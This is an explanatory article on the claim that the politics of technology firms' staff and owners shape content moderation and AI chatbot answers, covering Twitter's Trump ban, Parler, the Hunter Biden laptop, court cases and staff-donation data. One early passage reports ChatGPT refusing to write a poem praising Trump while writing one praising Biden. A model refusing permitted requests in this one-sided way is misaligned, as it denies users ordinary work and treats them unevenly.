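# Political Bias and Censorship in Technology Firms as a Risk of Advanced AI

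## The concern, stated as an argument

Critics of the large technology firms, most of them American conservatives, have argued for about a decade that the politics of the people who build and run these firms determine what everyone else can say and read. The complaint was first about the posts and accounts that social media companies removed. Since 2023 it has also been about artificial intelligence (AI), especially chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary prose. The critics reason that companies whose staff once decided who could address the public now supply much of what the public reads, and that the danger grows as the systems become more capable and more people rely on them. Some consider it the greatest danger of advanced AI.

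The best-known case on social media is Twitter's removal of Donald Trump. On January 8, 2021, two days after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, Trump, who was still president, posted two messages. The first promised that the 75 million Americans who had voted for him would have "a GIANT VOICE long into the future". The second announced that he would not attend his successor's inauguration. Twitter (2021) explained that it had considered the messages in light of the riot and the account's behaviour in the preceding weeks, and judged them "highly likely to encourage and inspire people to replicate the criminal acts". It permanently suspended the account under its rule against glorifying violence. Neither message mentions violence, so the decision rested on how Twitter's staff expected others to interpret them. Readers of Twitter's statement can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending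 on whether they trust the staff's judgement or suspect their politics.

In the AI case, a Twitter user showed in early February 2023 that ChatGPT would not write a poem about Trump's positive attributes but would write one about Joe Biden, then the president. According to the news report *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), the chatbot declined the first request on the ground that it did not produce "partisan, biased or political" content, and answered the second with verses about "a leader with a heart so true". The post drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, got the same pair of responses in mid-April, but when they tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem.

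### How platforms moderate and how chatbots get their answers

Content moderation is a platform's rules and decisions on what to remove, label, rank lower or leave up. Its most severe form is deplatforming, which means removing a person or group from a service altogether, or removing a service from the app stores or hosting it needs. Both happened to Alex Jones, who broadcast conspiracy theories. Facebook, Apple, YouTube and Spotify took down his material in August 2018, and a month later Apple removed the app for his site, InfoWars, from its store. The practice is older than the internet and has also been used against the left. In 1951 the University of California used a rule against "propaganda" to keep the socialist Max Shachtman from speaking at Berkeley.

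In moderation, a company decides what happens to posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot's text is written by the company's own product, and no employee reads each answer before it goes out. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes how the model produces an answer. The model breaks language into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it calculates how likely each token is to come next, picks one of the most likely, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Any political leaning in the answers must come from whatever set those probabilities, and a company can influence them at three points.

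In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, much of it from the open internet. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing "instead of turning left, she turned ___". A model trained on billions of such sentences picks up grammar, many facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases of the people who wrote them. The collection can be hundreds of terabytes, and Ji and colleagues point out that even the developers generally do not know everything in it.

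The next stage is post-training, which OpenAI and many others call fine-tuning. The company trains the model further on examples, ratings and written rules that shape how it answers. In the most common method, people rank sample answers according to the company's guidelines. A second model learns from these rankings to predict which answers people will prefer, and the company uses that model's scores to adjust the language model. Another method, developed by the AI company Anthropic, replaces most of the human rankings with a list of principles and has a model evaluate and revise answers against them. Neither method covers every question in advance. OpenAI's guidelines list a few categories of request, and the model generalises from the rated examples to everything else.

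The poem may be an example of that gap between rule and result. People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule against discussing Trump or trained ChatGPT to avoid him. The article suggests that raters would have marked down inflammatory answers of all kinds, and because much online writing about Trump is inflammatory, the model may have learned to avoid the subject as well as the tone.

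The third point is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company gives a deployed model and that users usually do not see. Changing it requires no new training, so a company can do it overnight. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that in July 2025 Elon Musk's AI company gave its chatbot, Grok, new instructions to assume that some information from the media is biased, and that users soon accused it of leaning right.

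### From news feeds to chatbots, 2016 to 2026

The dispute over platforms took its current form in 2016, when the technology site Gizmodo reported that Facebook routinely suppressed some conservative news. Two years later, at a hearing covered by The Texas Tribune (2018), Senator Ted Cruz quoted that story to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and accused the company of "bias and censorship". Zuckerberg answered that he understood the worry, because Silicon Valley is "an extremely left-leaning place", and that he tried to root bias out of the company's work. CBS News' *Cruz To Zuckerberg* records that Cruz also asked whether Facebook had ever taken down an ad or page from Planned Parenthood, the progressive group MoveOn or any Democratic candidate, and that Zuckerberg said he was not aware of one.

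An ongoing complaint became a central grievance in January 2021, when Twitter permanently suspended Trump's account and closed some 70,000 others that it linked to the riot or to the far-right QAnon movement. BBC's *Twitter 'permanently suspends' Trump's account* (2021) described a wider "purge" of the online platforms that Trump and his supporters used. Musk bought Twitter in the autumn of 2022 and restored Trump's account that November, after 51.8% of voters in a poll of users favoured doing so.

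OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, within days of Trump's return to Twitter, and people almost immediately began applying the argument to AI. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since broken with the company, called the poem "a serious concern". In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued explicitly that the fight over limits on AI repeats the fight over moderation, as Gordon (2023) reports in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*. By 2024, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, Musk was leading an effort to redefine "AI safety" as the removal of such limits.

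The US government began acting on this concern in July 2025, when President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A second order, on December 11, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain how the law on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). Under the proposal (FTC, 2026), the agency could treat a company as deceiving its customers if the company distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends.

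### The five premises

Few of the people who voice this concern set it out step by step. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. The people who build and run the leading technology firms lean one way politically, on the usual telling to the left.
2. That lean shaped content moderation on the platforms those firms run.
3. A lean of the same kind shapes what the firms' AI models say.
4. AI models with a political lean change what people think, and do so at scale.
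5. A few firms control the technology, and outsiders cannot easily check what those firms do with it.

Therefore, political control of AI is a major risk, and for some critics the greatest one.

The first premise doesn't specify which people at technology firms it covers. Engineers, executives and owners may vote differently, and they have different powers over a product. In 2018 the conservative magazine City Journal called it "a truism that Silicon Valley leans left" but added that the average technology millionaire is hard to place ideologically.

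Premise 2 is a causal claim. To establish it, a critic has to show that the staff's politics explain the removal of conservatives, which a list of removals cannot do alone. The critic then uses the premise as a track record, reasoning that if people at these firms slanted one product towards their own views, they should be expected to slant the next.

The third premise contains two claims that are often confused. The first is that the models have a political lean, meaning that they consistently tend to favour one side of contested political questions. Stanford GSB summarises a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The second claim is about where a lean comes from. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington,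 put it in its strongest form when he told The College Fix (2023) that OpenAI "deliberately retrained" ChatGPT "to hew to left-wing ideology". OpenAI said in February 2023 that its guidelines forbid reviewers to favour any political group and that biases which emerge anyway are "bugs, not features". Ratings of answers cannot settle this disagreement, because both Domingos and OpenAI accept that slanted answers occur.

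Premise 4 combines a claim about persuasion with a claim about reach. In early 2023, Semafor compared ChatGPT's political weight to that of a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, but granted the worry that it might one day become the place where most people look things up. Use has since grown. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for information about elections. The range is wide because the surveys worded the question differently, and it may leave out the AI summaries in search results, which 65% of Americans say they come across at least sometimes. The premise also depends on persuasion, because a slanted answer that millions read would do little harm if nobody believed it.

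The last premise is that AI development is both concentrated and secretive. Ji and colleagues estimated that training a leading model cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars even in 2023, and the firms that can afford this keep their best models and the make-up of their training data to themselves. In 2018, City Journal had raised the same problem with search results and news feeds, asking whether outsiders could tell if there was "an algorithmic finger on the scale". OpenAI has shared the concern about concentration, writing in 2023 that deciding the limits of its systems' behaviour alone would break its Charter commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power".

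### Which premises depend on which

Critics usually present the five premises together, but each could be true while others are false. A firm's staff could lean heavily to the left and still apply its moderation rules evenly, which would make the first premise true and the second false. Similarly, a model could have a marked political lean without persuading anyone.

The most important distinction is between premises 1 and 3. A model can lean left for reasons other than its makers' politics, because pretraining text and raters' habits can both produce a lean that no one at the firm wanted. Grok is a difficult case for anyone who infers a model's politics from its owner's. Musk had been attacking "woke" AI for more than two years when the political scientist Andy Hall and two colleagues tested the models available in late summer 2025. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that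 Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of those models.

Premise 5 does not depend on which way the firms lean. If a few firms can tilt what a large public reads, and nobody outside can check, then whoever owns the firms next, or whoever can put pressure on the owners, could use that power. But concluding that this is "the greatest risk" requires a comparison with the other dangers of AI, and none of the five premises contains one.

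People on the left have the same worry, but their argument starts from a company's owner rather than from its workforce, as the conservative argument does. After the changes to Grok in July 2025, the blog post *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* warned that those who control how AI is trained "will control our prevailing narratives". Many conservatives could say the same about OpenAI. Axios noted that Musk, despite his talk of free speech, had limited users of his own platform who criticised him or his companies.

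The left also worries about the federal government. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), in the Washington Post, describes fears among Democrats that Trump's order on neutral AI will push chatbots to the right. *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for "Woke AI"* (Ludwig, 2026), in the left-wing outlet Truthout, presents the FTC's proposal as a move to censor models that recognise historical injustices. Civil libertarians also object. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

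By the midterm elections of November 2026, each side could cite a chatbot as evidence of political bias. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used an interface for software developers and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

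## The politics of people who work at and run technology firms

The phrase "Silicon Valley" covers engineers and other ordinary staff, the people who write and apply a platform's rules, and the founders, executives and investors who can overrule both. Considering these three groups separately helps to test the first premise.

### Engineers and other staff

Public voter registration and campaign donation records give clues to the politics of a firm's workforce. Thirty states and the District of Columbia record the party a voter registers with, and federal filings list the employers of people who give $200 or more to political campaigns.

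Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, matched LinkedIn profiles to voter files to find the party registrations of 34.5 million American workers from 2012 to 2021. Across the whole sample, 40% were Democrats and 29% were Republicans. Democrats led by 35 percentage points at Google, while Republicans led by 22 at Boeing. Google was the fourth most Democratic of the largest employers, but ranked 24th after they adjusted for location, demographics and industry. These factors therefore account for much of its Democratic lean.

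Firms like Google seem to attract Democrats more than they turn employees into Democrats. Chinoy and Koenen compared the 2016 party registrations of people who made similar job moves before and after that year. They attributed about 80% of the link between a worker's party and the workplace's to people's choice of employer, and the other 20% to the influence of the workplace. People who already belonged to a party hardly changed. The sorting is also not recent. Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026) quotes a paper by Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan, who found that the average Democrat's coworkers were 11.1 points more Democratic than the average Republican's in 2012, and 11.0 points more in 2024.

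Donations look more lopsided. The communications and electronics sector gave about 80% of its donations in the 2024 election cycle to Democrats, and the ratio was similar at Google and Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025). In the 2022 cycle, employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta gave 15% of their donations to Republicans. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, treated this as a shift to the right because the share had been lower in the two previous cycles. Jones (2024), in *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*, found that workers at Musk's companies X (formerly Twitter), Tesla and SpaceX had given overwhelmingly to Democrats, while Musk spent more than $75 million to elect Donald Trump and other Republicans.

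These percentages overstate the lean of the ordinary employee. Chinoy and Koenen could link about a tenth of their sample to a political donation, and in that group 59% were Democrats and 22% Republicans, a much wider gap than among workers as a whole. Donation shares also leave out the independents and members of small parties who made up nearly a third of the sample. The standard totals for each company include gifts from owners and from the families of owners and workers, according to *US tech workers show strong support for Harris* (2024), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The choice of record can also change which party a firm's staff appear to favour. In *VRscores*, a data set covering more than 534,000 employers, measures based on registrations and on donations gave different answers for one employer in five.

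Voter registrations also have gaps, since non-citizen engineers cannot register. But both records point the same way, and the first premise is true of ordinary staff at the large technology firms.

### Policy and moderation staff

Much less is known about the politics of the people who matter most to the complaint about content moderation. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, used job titles to identify corporate policy staff, who follow regulation, advise management and argue the company's case to outsiders. Among those whose party registration they could find, 46% were Democrats and 26% Republicans, compared with 41% and 26% of all the companies' workers. Republicans were more common among lobbyists (31%), who have to get on with politicians of both parties, but 55% of lobbyists were Democrats.

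These figures cover every industry, and Hall and Sun tried to exclude people who work on content policy, so the figures don't directly measure the politics of moderators. The most disputed decision was Twitter's suspension of Trump in January 2021, and the nearest available figure covers all Twitter employees who donated. Jones reported that they gave 15 times as much to Democrats and progressive groups as to the other side in the 2020 cycle. The few people who made the decision may or may not have been among those donors.

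### What founders believed in 2017

Technology millionaires have a reputation for being hard to place politically, and the best survey of them explains why. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. They tested their questions on part of the sample, registered their predictions, and then approached 4,245 others in the last week of February 2017. Of these, 691 (16%) replied, and the researchers dropped 88 from outside the United States. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 donors to the two parties and 1,636 members of the public, including some millionaires.

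The founders were Democrats by a wide margin. In 2016, 75% had supported Hillary Clinton and 9% Trump. They were as liberal as Democratic donors on social issues, with 96% supporting same-sex marriage and 82% supporting gun control. Despite their libertarian reputation, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Only 24% agreed that government should do nothing except provide defence and police protection.

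On regulation and labour they sounded like Republicans. Some 82% thought that the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, a view that only 18% of Democratic donors shared. Broockman and colleagues also asked people to choose between four combinations of views on regulating business and on taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes:

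| Preferred combination | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Do not regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, do not tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

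Self-interest could explain these views, since regulation threatened the founders' companies. To test this, the researchers asked half of each group whether Uber's practice of raising fares at busy times was fair, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% approved of Uber's pricing and 96% approved of the florists', although they had no financial stake in florists. Most of the public thought the florists' increases were unfair. Stanford computer science students already held many of the founders' views, while biology students did not, which suggests that people bring these attitudes into the industry.

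This survey gives critics some support, because disputes over moderation and chatbots are mostly about social issues, on which the founders were most liberal. But the results are weak evidence about the heads of Google or Meta, because the typical respondent ran a company with roughly 100 employees. They also date from the first weeks of Trump's first term.

### The split between bosses and workforce

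By 2025 some of the most powerful people in the industry had moved to Trump's side. In *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, Riccardi (2025) names Musk, who was then cutting federal agencies for the president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Sacks had become the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google attended the inauguration, and Zuckerberg gave $1 million towards it.

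Most technology workers still supported Democrats in 2024. Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris. The county swung 8 points towards Trump, as did California as a whole. Not everyone in the county works in technology, but Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* reports that political donors working at Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Apple also overwhelmingly backed Democrats that year. Lenny Siegel, a former mayor of Mountain View, where Google is based, told Riccardi that the shift was confined to "a handful of people who've gotten the attention".

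It is hard to tell how many of that handful changed their political views. Zuckerberg began to praise Trump after Trump had threatened to imprison him, which looks more like caution than a change of mind. Others objected to the Biden administration's plans to regulate AI and cryptocurrencies, according to the report that Political Wire quotes. Regulation is the issue on which founders disagreed with the Democratic Party in 2017, so some of these executives may have changed parties without changing their views. Jones notes that technology executives used to donate in a more united way and are now splitting into a left-wing and a right-wing faction.

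The first premise must therefore specify a date as well as a group. The claim that the people who run technology firms lean left was a fair summary of founders in 2017, but it no longer describes the industry's leaders. Several of the people with the most control over platforms and models now support a Republican president or take care not to offend him.

### Staff at AI companies

Federal filings for the 2026 elections are early evidence of the politics of the people who build leading AI models. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000, by the end of March 2026. The main recipients of the Anthropic money were Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, two Democrats running for Congress who had each led the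 effort to pass a state AI safety law.

The filings are poor evidence that AI companies are full of loyal Democrats. Bores was running in a Democratic primary, so his donors were choosing him over other Democrats, and his record on AI set him apart. Jan Leike, a senior Anthropic researcher, gave to both the Democratic and the Republican fund of Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour rules for AI. Anthropic employees had also given about $119,000 to the company's new political fund, AnthroPAC, which Transformer expected to support candidates of both parties. The donations show that some staff care intensely about AI regulation, but not how they would vote if AI were not an issue, or what they think about abortion or immigration, the kind of subjects on which critics accuse chatbots of bias.

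The donors are also few. Transformer's average of $12,500 per Anthropic donor implies that about 70 people gave. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, traced to staff. For xAI, the maker of Grok, Jones found only negligible donations in the 2024 cycle, so they are not evidence of the politics of the people who trained Grok.

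The filings show that a company's staff and its leaders can support opposite sides. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife put $50 million into two political networks, one of which campaigned against Bores. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his employees gave to the same side.

### How staff politics could reach a product

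None of this is evidence that anyone's politics changed a product, but shared views could affect products without anyone intending it. Staff choose which problems to work on, and a team that worries more about hate speech than about wrongful removals will probably build the tool for finding hate speech first. Staff also set defaults and write guidelines. When nearly all of them agree, they can mistake a contested assumption for common sense, because nobody objects to a guideline's wording or to the example chosen to illustrate it.

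Employees can also openly pressure management. Early in Trump's first term, Google workers walked out over his immigration restrictions, and their chief executive and a co-founder joined them. According to the Benton Institute's summary, young, mostly liberal technologists once "pushed their companies hard" over policy, but this is changing fast. Riccardi's account of an April 2025 protest in San Jose suggests why. No executives came, the companies had been laying people off, and a technology worker who directed the march would not give his full name.

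Other people inside and outside a firm push back against the influence of its employees' politics. An owner can overrule the staff, as Musk did when he bought Twitter, which employed many Democratic donors, and restored Trump's account. Lawyers worry about liability, and advertisers want customers from both parties. Hall and Sun write that policy teams steer products away from designs that might provoke a political backlash, so a policy employee may have to restrain instincts she shares with her colleagues. Governments can threaten firms directly, and the Trump administration's demand for neutral AI gives companies a financial reason to avoid visibly leaning left.

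Public statements provide the closest thing to a measure of whose politics prevail within a firm. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) identified 9,917 occasions between 2008 and 2025 on which large American companies took a side on a partisan issue such as climate change, abortion or race. The stances were overwhelmingly liberal, and Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were among the ten most active companies. Firms with more Democrats among their employees, executives and directors took more liberal stances. Other differences between firms could explain that pattern, so the study also followed each firm over time. Most of the links weakened in that analysis, but the link with the board's politics remained positive and statistically significant.

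This suggests that a company's public positions depend more on the people in charge than on the workforce. The timing also supports this, since the average company took about two stances in 2021 and 0.7 in 2024, and employees' opinions are unlikely to have changed that quickly. But a company can issue a press release without changing its moderation rules or its models, so showing that these positions affect its products requires evidence from the products themselves.

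## Content moderation, censorship and government pressure

The best evidence of why platforms removed content comes from a few disputed decisions in 2020 and 2021. Companies rarely explain their reasoning in detail, but lawsuits, congressional inquiries and the sale of Twitter have exposed some employees' internal messages about these cases. Critics call the decisions censorship, a word with two meanings.

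### What counts as censorship

Censorship in the strict sense means the state suppressing speech through bans, licences, prosecutions or threats. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids only this kind, because it restrains governments and not private companies. The term also has a wider sense, in which any gatekeeper that dominates a channel of communication can censor.

A 2021 Texas law, House Bill 20 (HB 20), defines censorship broadly and applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. According to the *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) from NetChoice and CCIA, two trade associations suing to overturn the law, its definition of "censor" includes bans and removals as well as steps to "de-boost, restrict, deny equal access or visibility to" a post.

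Censorship by proxy means a government getting a private company to suppress speech that the government does not ban itself. If officials force the company to remove a post, the removal is censorship in the strict sense. American courts therefore try to separate coercion from persuasion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that could not ban books itself but sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not use their power over businesses to punish a speaker indirectly.

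The wide definition needs limits, or it would cover every decision to leave something out. A newspaper that rejects an article is making an editorial choice about its own publication, and the writer can usually submit it elsewhere. Spam control targets behaviour, such as posting the same link thousands of times, whatever opinion the link supports. A platform can also defend a removal well by citing a published rule, if the rule existed before the post and the company would have applied it to the other side. With these limits, a dominant company censors when it suppresses lawful speech because of the view expressed.

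The definition of censorship affects what evidence a critic needs and what the remedy is. Under the strict definition, the critic must show that officials coerced the company, and the remedy is to restrain officials. Under the wide definition, the critic must show why the company acted, and the obvious remedy is a law governing what content it must carry. Such a law may itself be censorship under the strict definition.

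### The removal of Donald Trump's accounts

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, he gave several journalists access to internal messages. In December 2022 they began publishing extracts, known as the Twitter Files. Because the journalists chose the extracts and the full archive is not public, the files are better evidence of what particular employees wrote than of how Twitter usually behaved.

One of the journalists, Bari Weiss, published messages from January 8, 2021, the day Twitter banned Trump. The employees who first assessed his two posts found no violation. Within about 90 minutes, Vijaya Gadde, the head of legal and policy, asked whether one of them might be "coded incitement". Other staff then suggested that the post broke the rule against glorifying violence if "American Patriots", Trump's phrase for his voters, referred to the rioters. Meanwhile, more than 300 employees had signed a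 letter accusing the company of helping Trump inflame the riot.

Of the four cases, Twitter's ban on Trump offers the strongest evidence that employees' views affected a decision. Staff pressed for action, and managers adopted a reading of the rules that the first reviewers had rejected. But the ban came two days after a riot, so it is hard to separate the staff's hostility to Trump from their fear of more violence. Twitter had also bent its rules in his favour before. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former policy employee, told a House committee in February 2023 that Twitter did not enforce its rule on abuse of immigrants when Trump wrote in 2019 that four congresswomen should "go back" to where they came from, and that it then removed that phrase from the rule's examples. Pressure from the executive branch is unlikely to explain the ban, since Trump still led that branch, although prominent Democrats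 had called for his removal.

Twitter's ban on Trump was not censorship in the strict sense, and whether it was censorship in the wide sense depends on how far Twitter was enforcing an existing rule. Facebook's suspension of him had a clearer problem. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review such decisions, agreed in May 2021 that Trump's posts had broken the rules but objected that no published rule allowed an indefinite suspension.

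### Parler's loss of app stores and hosting

Parler was a social network with light moderation and many conservative users. Between January 8 and 11, 2021, Google and Apple removed its app from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting Parler, which took the site offline. Amazon told Parler that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler could not keep up with removing them.

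Parler sued Amazon, alleging that it had acted from political animus and to protect Twitter from a competitor. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She called the evidence of a scheme with Twitter "dwindlingly slight" and noted that Parler had not denied that violent posts were on its site. A group of Amazon employees had publicly demanded that the company drop Parler, but no public internal documents like the Twitter Files show whether executives listened to them. The public record therefore supports the companies' stated reason better than a political one, but it does not rule out a political motive.

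The case also shows how hard dominance is to define. Amazon was one of many hosting companies, and Parler was back online with another host in about a month. But Apple's store was then the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone in the United States, and Parler's chief executive said that other suppliers had abandoned the company at the same time. Many businesses refusing the same customer at once can have the effect of a monopoly, even if each decides independently. Apple agreed to readmit Parler in April 2021, after Parler strengthened its moderation.

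### The Hunter Biden laptop story

On October 14, 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked links to the story, even in private messages, and locked the newspaper's account. The company cited its rule against distributing hacked material, although it had no proof of a hack and the Post said the files came from a computer repair shop. Twitter began allowing the links within two days but kept the account locked for about two weeks.

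Matt Taibbi's instalment of the Twitter Files shows employees struggling to justify the block that day. A communications executive asked whether the company could "truthfully claim" that its policy covered the story. Yoel Roth, who led the team handling election interference, wrote that the facts were unclear but that Twitter was erring on the side of caution because of "the lessons of 2016". Russian hackers stole emails from Democrats that year, and politicians and reporters later blamed the platforms for helping to spread Russian propaganda. Roth told the House in 2023 that Twitter was wrong to block the story and had done so to avoid repeating the mistakes of 2016.

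Critics point out that Roth had tweeted in 2017 about "actual Nazis in the White House". His politics may have made the threat to Biden seem more serious, though he said in a later interview that he had not been comfortable with removing the story. The messages contain more about hacking and past failures than about helping Biden. They are good evidence of a hasty, bad decision and weaker evidence of a partisan plan.

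Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the block. But the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had spent months warning platforms to expect leaks of hacked material before the election. It had held the laptop since 2019 and knew it was real. Laura Dehmlow, an FBI official, told House investigators that someone at Twitter asked about the laptop on the day of the story. She said one of her colleagues confirmed that it was genuine before another interrupted with "no further comment". The FBI encouraged the companies' suspicions and did little to correct them. It did so under Trump's administration, which makes a plot by officials to elect Biden harder to believe.

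### Claims that COVID-19 came from a laboratory

Government pressure is much better documented in the fourth case. On February 8, 2021, Facebook announced that it would remove claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured", saying it had consulted the World Health Organization and others. This wording did not exactly match the theory that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, but the rule also affected posts about a leak. Facebook dropped the rule in late May, when President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate both a natural origin and a laboratory accident.

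In his *Murthy Dissent* (2024), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Facebook at first only ranked such posts lower, and began removing them after "tense conversations with the new Administration". He relied on a report by Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee, which quotes Facebook emails. In July 2021, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked why the company had removed the claims. The head of content policy replied that it had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and should not have removed them.

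The email is stronger evidence of Facebook's motive than a statement prepared for Congress, because it was written within months of the removals and only for colleagues. It suggests that Facebook would not have removed these posts without outside pressure, though "and others" could include journalists and health bodies. It does not show that anyone threatened Facebook. The error was also partly scientific, since Facebook had treated an open question as settled.

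### What Zuckerberg said about motive

In an August 2024 letter to Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta, Facebook's parent company, for months in 2021 to remove COVID-19 content, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions were Meta's own. He also wrote that, following an FBI warning about Russian disinformation, Facebook had temporarily reduced the reach of the Hunter Biden laptop story while it waited for fact-checkers, and that it should not have done so.

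Zuckerberg's letter supports the claim of government pressure but is little evidence of the politics of Meta's staff. He also had a reason to blame Democrats, because he was writing to a Republican who had threatened him with contempt of Congress a year earlier. The letter is therefore most useful where the 2021 emails confirm it.

On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. He called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said that moving moderation teams from California to Texas would help address concerns about biased employees. He didn't present evidence that employees had applied the rules unevenly.

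Meta's new policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that in December 2024 the company removed millions of pieces of content a day, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. At that volume, even unbiased moderators would wrongly remove many conservative and liberal posts. Trump said "probably" when asked whether Zuckerberg was changing Meta's rules in response to his past threats. The change is therefore evidence that a company may adjust its moderation to please whichever party holds power, but it does not by itself show that the old rules were partisan.

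### Can a state forbid platforms to moderate by viewpoint?

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop what their leaders saw as platforms' bias against conservatives. Florida's SB 7072 prohibits platforms from banning political candidates, gives special protection to posts by or about candidates and posts by news organisations, and requires platforms to apply their standards consistently. Texas's HB 20 prohibits platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Both laws also require disclosures. NetChoice and CCIA, which represent companies including Meta and Google, sued both states.

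The appeals courts disagreed. In the Florida case, the Eleventh Circuit held that the First Amendment protects moderation as editorial judgement. In the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit held that moderation is not speech and compared platforms to "indispensable conduits" for other people's information, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*.

The Supreme Court set aside both decisions on July 1, 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. The majority reasoned that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards produces an expressive work, much as the editor of an anthology does. The government may not alter that work merely to get a better ideological balance. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it is not the state's job to "un-bias" private speech. This reasoning protects a feed such as Facebook's whether or not its moderators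 are biased.

The Court did not strike down either law, because the associations had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole. A court deciding such a challenge must first work out every activity the law covers, which might include private messages or payment apps as well as news feeds. It must then decide which applications of the law violate the First Amendment and compare them with the legitimate ones. Neither appeals court had done this. The majority also left open how the Constitution treats a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and not to the company's own standards.

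Florida has since tried to use that opening, arguing that algorithms choose what users see without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (June 18, 2026) rejected the argument because people write the standards that the algorithms incorporate. Judge Robert Hinkle added that a state might have more room to regulate a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them engaged. He also found it "literally impossible" to comply with the text of the rule on candidates, which forbids placing their posts above or below others. The case is going to trial because too many facts remained in dispute for either side to win without one. In the meantime, the parties are following the parts of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit approved, which block most of the disputed provisions.

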